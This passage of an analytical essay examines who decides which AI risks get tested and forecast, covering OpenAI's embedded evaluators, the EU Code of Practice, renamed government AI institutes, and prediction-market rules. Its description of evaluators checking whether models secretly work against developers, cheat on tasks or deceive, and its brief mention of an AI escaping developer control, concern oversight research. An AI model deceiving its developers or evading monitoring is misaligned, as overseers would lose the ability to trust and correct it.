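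OpenAI's terms are tighter. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them four good picks but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. These are the main ones:

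| Evaluator | What it will examine | Some of the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; findings from staff conversations need OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training by trial and reward | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
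| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models while they are being trained | The main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed and for publication to be delayed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such conditions publicly as essential to the agreement. According to an Apollo statement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

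Critics were more worried about the evaluators' limited access to information inside OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff can talk freely only with employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive.

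A rule like this can keep an issue from coming up. An employee who worries about a neglected risk would have to tell the company that she wants to discuss it with an outsider. OpenAI might well approve the conversation, but she might never ask, much as Springdale's school administrators kept quiet at town meetings. Nobody would have refused her, and the evaluators wouldn't know that they had missed something.

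OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. Evaluators can also ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Some caution is reasonable, because giving outsiders access to a company's most sensitive systems is a security risk, and no law required OpenAI to do it.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* contains what may be the most useful safeguard. OpenAI decides whether Transluce gets any additional access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This puts on record limits that might otherwise have gone unnoticed, though it only helps with questions that Transluce thinks to ask. Transluce can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which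 will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

There is already evidence that such questions can change what a company does. Earlier in 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI watched its internal AI agents. They found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models.

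All four of OpenAI's new agreements cover alignment, meaning whether models do what their developers intend, and related safeguards. This is unsurprising, since the evaluators specialise in these subjects. But none of the agreements provides for an outsider to examine who labels OpenAI's training data, how much energy the company uses, or whether people are becoming too reliant on ChatGPT. An evaluator with employee-like access could help answer those questions.

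### Four risks in the European Code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess "systemic risks". Lawmakers left the details to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and almost 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and campaign groups, could comment.

The first draft, in November 2024, listed six systemic risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, kept four. Automated AI research no longer had its own entry, and discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies could consider.

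Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that a code of practice was narrowing a law that elected legislators had agreed on. They particularly worried that companies would be free to ignore risks to fundamental rights and democracy. Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom group, left the process because it thought the draft neglected people's access to reliable information.

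The final Code, published in July 2025, gave them part of what they wanted. Every company that signs has to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It also has to consider what other systemic risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company makes this second assessment itself, so it could look into discrimination, conclude that the risk isn't systemic, and run no further tests. The European Commission's AI Office can challenge that conclusion, but it would have to raise the issue itself.

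The Act's definition gave the drafters a reason to treat the risks differently. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) explain in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that the Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Only a very capable model can provide much help with a biological weapon, but a much weaker one can discriminate against job applicants.

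Hacker and colleagues think this makes the definition too narrow. In finance, a risk is systemic if a failure can spread and damage the whole system, no matter how sophisticated the first bank to fail was. They propose four criteria for AI: the scale of the harm, whether it damages society beyond the sum of the individual injuries, whether it might be irreversible, and how unpredictably it could spread. If hundreds of employers and lenders rely on the same biased model, the same people may be turned down everywhere. That could count as systemic by these criteria even if no single decision did much damage.

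The drafters could answer that other EU rules already cover discrimination, but those rules have limits. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their effects on fundamental rights. Hacker and colleagues think it identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does, but it covers platforms rather than the models underneath them. The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems in sensitive areas such as education and justice, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that the EU has postponed these to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

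No single party clearly controlled the outcome. Companies lobbied for a narrower code, but the drafters kept manipulation on the compulsory list only three months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion, and OpenAI then signed the Code. Corporate influence may explain why discrimination came off the list, but it doesn't easily explain why manipulation stayed on. The legal definition doesn't fully explain that either, since weaker models can also manipulate people.

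Gardhouse and colleagues warn that the Act's reliance on industry self-regulation gives companies a lot of discretion, which could weaken the constraints on AI agents. They also find that the Act does too little to make AI agents' decisions fair, whereas the Code requires extensive precautions against their misuse. A company that follows the Code closely therefore tends to have much better evidence about misuse by hackers than about fairness.

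### Two governments rename their institutes

In November 2023, Britain set up the AI Safety Institute, the first government institute for testing advanced AI. On February 14, 2025, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that it would become the AI Security Institute and concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

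Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of AI on society, objected that the government had explicitly cut bias from the AI Security Institute's work. The government said it aimed to protect citizens from crime and threats to national security. It offered no evidence that bias was a minor problem or that someone else was addressing it.

In March 2025, Wired reported that researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute had received new instructions, which no longer mentioned AI safety or fairness and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. On June 3, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He called it "pro-innovation, pro-science" and said that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center would look for demonstrable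 risks in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

One researcher who had worked with the institute told Wired anonymously that dropping fairness could let algorithms discriminate against ordinary people unchecked. The objection had no publicly known effect.

The American institute may have changed what it tests less than its new name suggests. Its earlier mission statement, quoted in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026), already stressed misuse that could threaten public safety and national security. Both institutes kept testing for weapons and hacking. Companies also adapted quickly. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the two institutes as a way to build more secure systems.

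The new American center also added a question. Its September 2025 tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek included how often they repeated misleading Chinese government narratives. Bias had been about whether AI treats women or ethnic minorities fairly, but the US government was now more interested in political slant, as President Trump's July order on "ideological neutrality" had shown. Crenson had found that one issue can push another off a city's agenda. Political slant may have displaced fairness in a similar way, because a developer that measures political slant can truthfully say it tests for bias.

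These two cases best support the premise about control. Ministers made the decisions openly and had the authority to enforce them. In the British case, the government said which subject it was dropping. The ministers were also elected or answered to someone who was, so by Dahl's standard they had a better claim to set the agenda than OpenAI did. A British voter who wants the institute to study bias can campaign for it, although few elections are likely to be decided by the issue.

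### When a test passes for a standard

Abdu and Jacobs argue that choices like these are easy to overlook because people talk about AI evaluations as if they were standards. They use the US standards agency's definition, in which a standard is an agreed way to carry out a technical process, developed by experts in the subject and usually approved by a recognised professional body. For example, the International Organization for Standardization has voting procedures, rules for balancing the interests of groups, and policies for dealing with objections.

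In most fields the standard comes first, and a test then shows whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs say that AI developers have reversed the order. A company or research group publishes a test, others start to use it, and it gains the prestige of a standard. Passing it comes to mean that a model is safe or fair, although nobody first debated and agreed on what those words should mean.

The reversal also changes who counts as an expert. If people measure child safety with benchmarks, benchmark builders look like the authorities on it, and child protection specialists become less important. Companies also gain from having so many tests, because they can pick the ones that suit them. According to Abdu and Jacobs, the design of an evaluation contains "hidden governance decisions" about whose harms matter and which languages and cultures deserve attention.

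Abdu and Jacobs give the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who compared AI to aircraft and cars in testimony to the US Senate, said that the science of testing AI was in its infancy, and called for funding to improve it. They read this as an argument for delaying regulation and leaving the industry's technical experts in charge. That seems a little unfair, since Amodei was right that the tests were immature, and people who want strict regulation need better tests too. But insisting on better measurement first can postpone a rule for as long as the measurements remain imperfect.

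The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark, openly describes benchmarks as "both technical tools and diplomatic levers". It has argued that the country that sets the standards for measuring AI will have influence over everybody else.

Abdu and Jacobs want governments to make sure that standards come before tests, and that experts in each harm, the people affected and the general public have a say in both. They don't think turning every evaluation into a formal standard would solve the problem. Large companies have often dominated standards bodies, and from about the 1980s some firms formed small consortia to avoid the slower process of consulting everyone.

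The argument explains well why people may accept an omission without noticing it, but it is less useful for explaining why a particular question is missing. Abdu and Jacobs study how people talk about evaluations and don't trace any test from proposal to rejection. The deciders in the cases above also often avoided the language of standards. OpenAI said publicly that persuasion no longer met its own criteria, and both it and Anthropic said that no standards exist for embedded evaluators. Some evaluators have begun to fill that gap. Transluce, for instance, will describe its working conditions according to a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

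The European Code is a good test of Abdu and Jacobs' remedy, because its drafters consulted almost everybody the two would want to include. The drafters still removed discrimination from the compulsory list, but the consultation made that choice visible, and the objectors won a duty to consider fundamental rights. A fairer process can give people a better chance of being heard without guaranteeing the outcome they want.

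### The case for testing the worst risks first

OpenAI, the European drafters and both governments could reply that testing is expensive and that the worst risks should take priority. A one in 1,000 chance that a model will help somebody kill 100,000 people amounts to 100 expected deaths, which is more than many harms that are certain to happen would cause. People rarely demand tests for such disasters because they have never seen one, so voters choosing the agenda might well neglect them.

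This is a good reason to list severe risks and test for them thoroughly, but it doesn't mean that every additional test should go to a risk on the list. Suppose that ten teams already test for the disaster, and an eleventh would prevent just 1% of the expected deaths, or one death. Suppose also that a neglected harm kills 20 people, and the first proper test for it would lead to changes that prevent half of those deaths. The same money would prevent ten times as many deaths if spent on the neglected harm, even though that harm is much less severe. The choice should depend on how much the next test would achieve, which a ranking by severity alone can't show.

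The reply also fits some omissions better than others. It works fairly well for the British institute, which has security expertise and access to secret information that academics lack, and could reasonably leave bias to researchers who need neither. It works less well for OpenAI's decision on persuasion, because people with different incentives looked at the same risk and ranked it higher. The European drafters kept manipulation among their four risks, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the capabilities its safety framework tracks. OpenAI may still have been right, but a careful expert could clearly have ranked the risk differently.

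Severity is irrelevant to some of the other limits. Letting evaluators talk to more employees or telling mathematicians who was paying for the problems they wrote would take no resources from biosecurity.

### Does somebody else ask the question?

Dahl, a pluralist, would have pointed out that these cases involve many gatekeepers. If OpenAI drops a question, a government institute, a university or a competitor may pick it up, so no single omission does much damage. Persuasion is a good subject for testing this argument.

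The British institute kept studying persuasion after it changed its name. In December 2025, its researchers and academic colleagues published a study in *Science* in which almost 77,000 participants talked to 19 language models about political issues. They found that techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the institute and Oxford University, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems persuaded people better than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

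The new study therefore answered the question OpenAI had dropped better than OpenAI's own tests were likely to. OpenAI had measured persuasion partly by comparing its models' arguments with those of Reddit users. The new study compared AI with people who persuade for a living, and it recorded whether listeners gave away real money. Together with the European Code and Google DeepMind's decision, the study is strong evidence that one company could not stop everyone else from examining persuasion.

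The pluralist reply is weaker on what a company must do after a worrying result. Under OpenAI's old framework, a high rating for persuasion would have obliged the company to add safeguards before it released the model. The June study was a research project and created no such obligation. It tested existing systems, so it would have to be repeated to show how persuasive the next model is. Google DeepMind's rule applies only to Google's models. The European Code binds OpenAI, but the company sends its detailed assessments to the AI Office and need not publish them in full, so voters may never learn what they contain.

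Asking the question also required an unusual institution, because experiments with tens of thousands of people are expensive and few universities could run them regularly. Most of the public evidence on this scale depends on a government that chose to pay for it. The same government had dropped bias from its institute's priorities with a single announcement.

The reply is harder to defend in the case of bias, because several gatekeepers moved in the same direction. Between February and June 2025, the British institute stopped focusing on bias, the European drafters took discrimination off the compulsory list, and the US government turned its attention to political slant. These decisions seem to have been independent, but for someone worried about discrimination, the effect was much the same as if they had been coordinated. Outside researchers still run many bias tests, because anyone with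 access to a released model can do so, but they can't make a developer respond to the results.

Pluralism fails most clearly when only the developer has the information needed to answer a question, such as how much content moderators are paid or how users' habits change over a year. Dozens of independent institutes make little difference in these cases unless at least one is allowed to examine the company's internal information.

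## Who writes, approves and forbids forecasting questions

Forecasting platforms could ask some of the questions that AI companies' tests leave out, because forecasters don't need access to a company's records to predict, for example, whether its models will be involved in a cyberattack next year. But the platforms have gatekeepers too, including a federal regulator in the United States.

### Four ways to choose the questions

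| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | What gets refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored tournament (US intelligence agencies, 2011–2015) | The sponsor | The sponsor | Subjects the sponsor doesn't need, and questions that are too easy or hopelessly hard |
| Moderated site (Metaculus) | Any user | Elected volunteers | Vague or obscure questions, individuals' deaths, most harmful acts |
| Commercial exchange (Kalshi, Polymarket) | Staff, with suggestions from users | The company, though a regulator may step in | Contracts that the law bars or few people would trade |
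| Open site (Manifold) | Any user | Nobody in advance | Very little, though staff can remove a market |

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence agencies, ran the sponsored tournament. Teams of researchers recruited volunteers and competed to produce the most accurate forecasts. Philip Tetlock, who co-led the winning team, writes in *Superforecasting* (2015, with Dan Gardner) that IARPA asked nearly 500 questions over four years. They included whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011 and whether gold would pass $1,850 an ounce. Forecasters could choose which questions to answer but couldn't add their own.

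IARPA wanted to find out which methods worked on the subjects its analysts cover, so it had good reason to keep control of the questions. But most of the forecasts covered periods of less than a year, so the tournament's results are weak evidence about how well people can foresee slower changes, such as a growing dependence on AI.

The Metaculus community elects its volunteer moderators, who usually approve suitable questions within a week or two. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell users to avoid questions about when particular people will die. The site also rejects most questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. If a question isn't ready, its proposer gets feedback and can revise it.

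Under Metaculus's rule on harmful acts, a question is usually unsuitable if someone who cared enough about the result to interfere would be doing something illegal or harmful. By that test, Metaculus should refuse to ask whether an AI-assisted attack will kill 100 people before 2030, since one way to make the answer yes is to carry out an attack. But moderators can make an exception when a forecast is clearly of public interest, and this question would be a good candidate. The guidelines also allow questions about deaths in aggregate, and Metaculus has long asked about global catastrophes, including ones caused by AI.

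Vagueness is probably a bigger obstacle. The guidelines cite "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as a question that would be great to answer but is too vague to stand alone.

Kalshi and Polymarket decide what to list. Users can suggest questions, but an exchange earns money from trading, so it has little reason to list an important but dull one. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American exchanges. According to the CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), an exchange can certify that its own contract complies with the law and list it one business day after the agency receives the certificate. The exchange therefore decides first, and the agency usually gets involved only if it objects.

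On Manifold, where people trade with play money, anyone can create a market in minutes, write its terms and normally decide how it resolves. Users don't have to convince anyone that a question is worth asking, but they still have to persuade people to trade on it, and a market with only a few traders is unlikely to influence a regulator.

### The market that the Pentagon cancelled in a day

In 2003, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was preparing the Policy Analysis Market. Traders would have bet on political stability, economic growth and military activity in eight Middle Eastern countries. A sample screen on the project's website also listed a few other possible events, including the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and a North Korean missile attack.

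On July 28, two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, held a press conference to denounce the market as a way of betting on terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, before anyone had made a trade. John Poindexter, who ran the DARPA office responsible for it, resigned within weeks.

Robin Hanson, an economist who helped design the market, has argued that the offensive examples had little to do with its main purpose. He later examined several hundred news articles about the project and found that better-informed ones tended to be more favourable. Hanson is hardly neutral, but a day does seem too short to consider whether the Pentagon could drop the assassination examples and keep the rest of the project.

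People with the authority to make this decision made it openly, so it was not a non-decision. It may have led to later non-decisions, if officials learned from it what not to propose. But the subject did not become taboo. Eight years later IARPA asked its forecasters about violent confrontations in the South China Sea, and no similar scandal followed. That suggests the senators objected mainly to letting people profit from violence, and that the government could still ask about it if nobody placed bets.

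### What American law forbids

In 2010, Congress let the CFTC prohibit contracts that involve terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or activity that breaks federal or state law, if it finds them contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, said it should prevent markets that "would allow citizens to profit from devastating events".

Congress also used the same law to ban contracts on films' box-office receipts. In June 2010, the CFTC had approved contracts on how much money a film called *Takers* would make in its opening weekend. Film studios had objected, but the agency concluded that the contracts weren't easy to manipulate and could help businesses manage risk. Congress passed the ban a month later, and the *Takers* contracts never traded. Onions are the only other commodity that the CFTC lists as an exception to its broad authority.

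The film case fits the premise that identifiable parties control which questions are asked, and fits it better than the ban on war contracts does. The film industry objected to a question about its own performance, and Congress gave the industry what it wanted even though the expert agency disagreed. Legislators may also have disliked the idea for other reasons, such as its resemblance to gambling.

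The CFTC implemented its new power in 2011 with a rule that an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" any of the five activities. The law firm Cahill describes the rule as a ban that did not define the activities or require the statute's public-interest analysis, and says that nearly every attempt to apply it caused a dispute.

The CFTC now denies that the rule was ever an automatic ban. Congress said only that the agency "may" prohibit such contracts, and both times the agency did so, it first made a finding about the public interest. But when the agency adopted the rule, it wrote that it had "determined to prohibit contracts based upon the activities". An exchange that read this in 2011 could reasonably have concluded that proposing a contract on war was pointless. If any did, the rule kept questions off the agenda without the agency having to refuse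 them, much as Bachrach and Baratz described.

Both refusals were of election contracts, from an exchange called Nadex in 2012 and from Kalshi in 2023. The CFTC blocked them partly because it thought trading them amounted to gaming. Kalshi sued and won in 2024. Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the agency dropped its appeal in May 2025, after a change of administration. The CFTC now says its reasoning in both cases was wrong.

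Americans can therefore trade on elections although Congress hasn't changed the relevant law since 2010. This happened because a company could afford to sue a federal agency, a judge agreed with the company, and new officials dropped the agency's appeal. Someone who wants a market on a neglected risk would have trouble repeating this if the market had no prospect of earning large trading fees.

### The new rule, step by step

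On June 12, 2026, the CFTC published a proposal to replace the 2011 rule. Under the proposal, the agency would ask three questions about a contract.

1. Does the payout depend on an event? Contracts on changes in interest rates, share prices, inflation and similar financial measures fall outside the rule.
2. Does that event belong to one of the five activities? A contract on whether Iran starts an armed conflict in the Strait of Hormuz involves war. A contract on how much crude oil passes through the strait does not, even though a war would affect the answer.
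3. Is the contract contrary to the public interest? The agency weighs its usefulness for managing risk and gathering information against the dangers of manipulation, unclear settlement and inside information. It also considers whether the exchange can police the trading.

The second step can catch contracts that seem unrelated to violence. Cleary Gottlieb's *Prediction Markets for Those Who Don’t Predict (and Those Who Do)* (2026) explains that a contract counts as involving terrorism, assassination or war if that is one of the ways the event could come about, unless the contract's terms rule it out. A contract on whether a president leaves office this year would presumably have to exclude assassination.

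The CFTC proposed not to ban any category of contract outright, but it would probably refuse several kinds, according to the Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs* (2026). These include bets on athletes' injuries, referees' decisions, high-school sports, and most wars and killings.

The CFTC approved a final version on December 4, according to CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after its publication in the *Federal Register*, so the earliest possible date is in February 2027. Its main differences from the 2011 rule are:

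| | Rule of 2011 | Rule of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Any that involve, relate to or reference a listed activity | Those whose payout depends on an event within a listed activity |
| Wording of the prohibition | Exchanges "shall not list" them | The CFTC can block them if it finds them contrary to the public interest |
| Definition of gaming | None | Recreation or entertainment with rules and measurable results, which depend on luck, skill or athletic ability |
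| End of a review | The CFTC has to approve or disapprove the contract | The contract may stay listed if the CFTC issues no order |

The practical difference may be small for war, terrorism and assassination. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) reports that the CFTC expects to find contracts that settle directly on these events contrary to the public interest in the "overwhelming majority of cases".

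The timetable could matter more. The CFTC has to begin a review within ten days of listing and give the exchange its concerns in writing by day 15. The exchange can offer changes or safeguards by day 30, and the agency has until day 90 to issue an order, unless the exchange requests or agrees to an extension. The contract can continue to trade if the two sides don't settle the matter, and a lot depends on this default, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model of school budgets. An understaffed or undecided agency will therefore tend to let through the questions that companies want to list.

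The proposal would also require the CFTC to support a refusal with written findings and explain any departure from its earlier decisions, so exchanges would learn more about why they were turned down. This comes closer to Dahl's standard for a legitimate omission than most of what AI companies do, because citizens can find out what the agency refused and ask Congress to overrule it.

The rule would have some odd results for AI risk. A contract on whether criminals will use AI in a cyberattack that costs a billion dollars would involve unlawful activity, so the CFTC could review it. A contract on whether a court will convict someone of such an attack probably wouldn't involve unlawful activity, because the agency treats a conviction as a lawful act by a court and gives Bernard Madoff's fraud as an example. A contract on which company will release the best model clearly falls outside the rule.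 It is unclear whether any of the five activities would cover an AI system escaping its developer's control if no human had broken a law.

### Is it worth forbidding bets on disasters?

A market on an attack could reward someone for carrying it out. Suppose contracts on an attack in a certain city cost 2 cents each and pay a dollar if it happens. Someone who bought a million of them for $20,000 and then carried out the attack would make $980,000. In practice, such a large order would push up the price and attract attention, and a regulated exchange has its customers' names. An anonymous exchange offers less protection. The danger is also greater for a murder, which one person can commit, than for a war, which hardly anyone can start.

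There is more evidence for the concern about insider trading. In January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. News outlets reported that an anonymous Polymarket trader had made about $400,000 by betting on his removal shortly beforehand. The timing made many people suspect inside knowledge, though the trader may have guessed luckily. A month later, the CFTC's enforcement staff issued an advisory on prediction markets after an American exchange had closed two insider-trading cases against its own members.

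Some economists welcome insiders because their trades make prices more accurate. This is a poor defence of markets on military operations, because an accurate price could warn the target. The CFTC adds that if only soldiers who can't legally trade know where an attack will happen, the price will reflect either uninformed guesses or illegal trades. That argument seems right for contracts on the time or place of a raid, but less convincing for contracts on whether two countries will be at war by the end of the year, because outsiders can follow troop movements and negotiations. IARPA's best forecasters did well on many such questions using public information.

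Banning these broader contracts can deprive people of useful information. The CFTC itself argues that prices can combine what many people know and help others make decisions. A shipping company worried about the Strait of Hormuz could still use a contract on oil traffic. But a family deciding whether to leave the region would learn less from it, since oil traffic can also fall because of a storm or a glut.

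The CFTC also treats the risk that a ban would drive trading to less regulated foreign exchanges as a point in a contract's favour. Polymarket's main exchange already operates outside the United States, so the concern is realistic. But the argument is strongest for the contracts people most want to trade, however harmful they are. A very popular market on an assassination would do well on this factor, so the factor shouldn't count for much on its own.

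The best reason to accept a betting ban is that people can forecast without betting money. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared a real-money market with a play-money market on 208 American football games and found them about equally accurate. Football has many fans and new results every week, so the finding may not apply to rare disasters. Still, if volunteer sites like Metaculus remain free to ask about war, forbidding Americans to bet on it probably loses only some of the information and removes most of the incentive to cause harm. Much more information would be lost if those sites also banned questions about war.

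### What people trade

Americans can legally trade on a wide range of subjects, but they mostly choose sport. The CFTC puts total trading on the prediction markets it regulates at more than $25 billion in 2025. In autumn 2025, news reports generally attributed about 90% of Kalshi's trading to sport, with elections, the economy, the weather, AI and everything else making up the rest. Polymarket's trading was more evenly divided, with large amounts in sport, politics and cryptocurrencies.

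Trading volume shows where an exchange that depends on fees will put its effort. It doesn't show how many questions the exchange lists, because a single football final can attract more money than a thousand contracts on science. Nor does it show that anyone kept a subject out, because an exchange could list contracts on every AI risk in the European Code and find that nobody wanted to trade them.

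Both companies have listed contracts on AI, many of them about competition between developers. In a typical contract, traders bet on which company will have the top model on LMArena at the end of the month. These contracts are easy to settle and give traders a result every few weeks, but the result would be much the same whether or not the winning model was safe.

Long-term risks make poor commercial contracts even if an exchange is willing to list them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a certain disaster by 2040. A contract that pays a dollar if it happens has an expected payout of 10 cents, but a trader who could earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay only about 5 cents for it today. Unless the exchange pays interest on the money, anyone who reads the price as a probability would think the risk is half what it is. A contract on human extinction has a bigger problem. Its price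 should be close to zero however likely extinction is, because nobody would be left to collect.

Metaculus doesn't depend on trading fees, and its guidelines name AI as one of seven main focus areas, alongside subjects such as health, geopolitics and the far future. Someone with a question about AI risk can therefore expect moderators to see it as part of the site's purpose, which is much harder to expect from an exchange that makes most of its money from sport. The list doesn't show how many Metaculus questions are about AI.

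### When platform questions become an AI exam

Researchers increasingly use these platforms' questions to test AI models. *ForecastBench*, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, has models estimate the probability of future events, so the answers can't be in their training data. It took questions from Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and a forecasting site for policy analysts, and generated others automatically from public data on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices.

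A model's score on a question is the squared difference between its probability and the result, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores 0.09, and lower is better. For platform questions that were still open, the original design compared the model's probability with the crowd's current forecast instead, so platform users supplied both the question and a temporary answer. If the crowd gave an event 10% and a model gave it 40%, the model also scored 0.09, even if its forecast later turned out to be closer to the result.

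The platforms' refusals also limit the benchmarks that use their questions. Prophet Arena, a benchmark from researchers at the University of Chicago, takes its events from Kalshi. If American law keeps war contracts off Kalshi, a model can do very well on such a test without forecasting a war. The test's designers had no part in that decision, and people who read the scores as a measure of general foresight may not know about the exclusion.

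Designers can correct some of this imbalance, for example by sampling fewer sports questions and more science questions, but they can't sample a question that no platform has published. ForecastBench's use of public data is a better remedy for questions about war, because its conflict questions don't depend on what an exchange may list. This approach works only for subjects on which somebody already publishes regular figures, which excludes many AI risks.

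If developers train their models to improve these scores, the platforms' choices could also affect what AI forecasters are good at. Skill at predicting elections and share prices may well carry over to other subjects, but Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that it is hard to infer real-world forecasting ability from benchmark results. A ministry that wants to use an AI model to forecast AI accidents should therefore first check how many questions about accidents the benchmark included.

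## How the need for a checkable answer shapes what forecasters are asked

A worry about AI can also stay off a forecasting platform because nobody knows how to tell whether it came true. Metaculus's moderators reject vague questions no matter who proposes them, and a forecast that no one can check is hard to score or trust. If most of the missing questions are missing for this reason, nobody has used power to keep them out. This is probably the strongest alternative to explaining the gaps by power, but it depends on how far people can make such questions checkable. Researchers have tried to do this for questions about AI since 2022, and their results show how much of the difficulty people can remove with effort.

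### Rigour and relevance

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance, both of which a forecasting question needs. A question is rigorous if an agreed fact will settle it, preferably soon, and relevant if the answer would help someone decide what to do about a risk. Whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100 is highly relevant, but the answer will come too late to use. Whether an AI model will score above 70% on a particular programming test by 2030 is easy to settle, but the answer may reveal very little about extinction.

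They think tournaments have favoured rigour partly because statisticians and economists designed them. These designers like clean scores, so they got better at measuring accuracy and took little interest in whether the questions were good. People with the same training find some questions easier to raise than others, so the harder ones could go unasked without anyone suppressing them. This is close to what Schattschneider meant by the mobilization of bias.

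The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that Tetlock co-founded, ran into the problem in 2022, when it held a tournament on threats to humanity's survival. The participants were experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The two groups often agreed on the short-run questions but disagreed strongly about the long-run dangers that those questions were supposed to help predict. If both groups expect the same events by 2030, those events can't show which group is right about 2100.

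One remedy is to ask about a cluster of early signs instead of a single one. Karger and colleagues give the example of AI disrupting white-collar work by 2040, for which experts in 2015 picked three early signs. Each sign in a good cluster correlates with the long-run outcome but not with the other signs. A second measure of software sales, for example, would add almost nothing to the first. Falling recruitment of junior lawyers and rising sales of AI accounting software might make a useful pair, because either could happen for unrelated reasons but both together would be stronger evidence of disruption.

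Somebody still has to pick the signs, and Karger and colleagues admit that they had no objective way to make sure that person chooses well. They proposed a score to help:

evidence ratio = (gap between the average forecasts if the sign appears and if it doesn't) / (average spread among forecasters)

In one illustration, forecasters put the chance of very fast economic growth by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030, and at 10% if it doesn't. If individual forecasts typically differ from the average by 10 points in both cases, the ratio of the 35-point gap to that spread is 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series would score about zero, because the answer wouldn't change anyone's growth forecast.

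The ratio has two weaknesses. It doesn't account for how likely the sign is, so a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo could score very well as a sign of nuclear extinction, even though the answer would almost certainly be "no" and nobody would learn anything from it. Karger and colleagues warn forecasters against such questions, but the formula doesn't lower their scores. It does lower a question's score when forecasters disagree about what the sign would mean, though that disagreement may be the best reason to ask.

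### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring for questions that can't be resolved in time to score the forecasts. Organisers randomly divide skilled forecasters into teams, and each team predicts another team's median answer. Suppose the question is whether an engineered pandemic will kill 100 million people by 2050. If one team predicts that the other's median will be 6% and it turns out to be 4%, the first team learns within days, instead of decades, that it was off by two percentage points.

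The hope is that forecasters will still report what they believe about pandemics. A team that can't talk to its rivals, and knows only that they are careful and skilled, will probably do best by studying the question and assuming its rivals will reach the same answer. This fails if the teams collude, or if everyone can guess an obvious answer, such as a well-known published estimate, without studying the question.

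Earlier experiments by Karger and others suggested that forecasts made this way were often as accurate as ordinary ones, at least in the short run. Nobody knows how well the method works for events decades away. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two teams may agree because they share the same misconception.

Reciprocal scoring could discourage dissent too. A forecaster who has good reason to put a risk at 20%, but expects everyone else to say 4%, will get a better score by saying 4%. People whose concerns are missing from the agenda often hold unusual views, so rewarding forecasters for matching the consensus might leave them out again.

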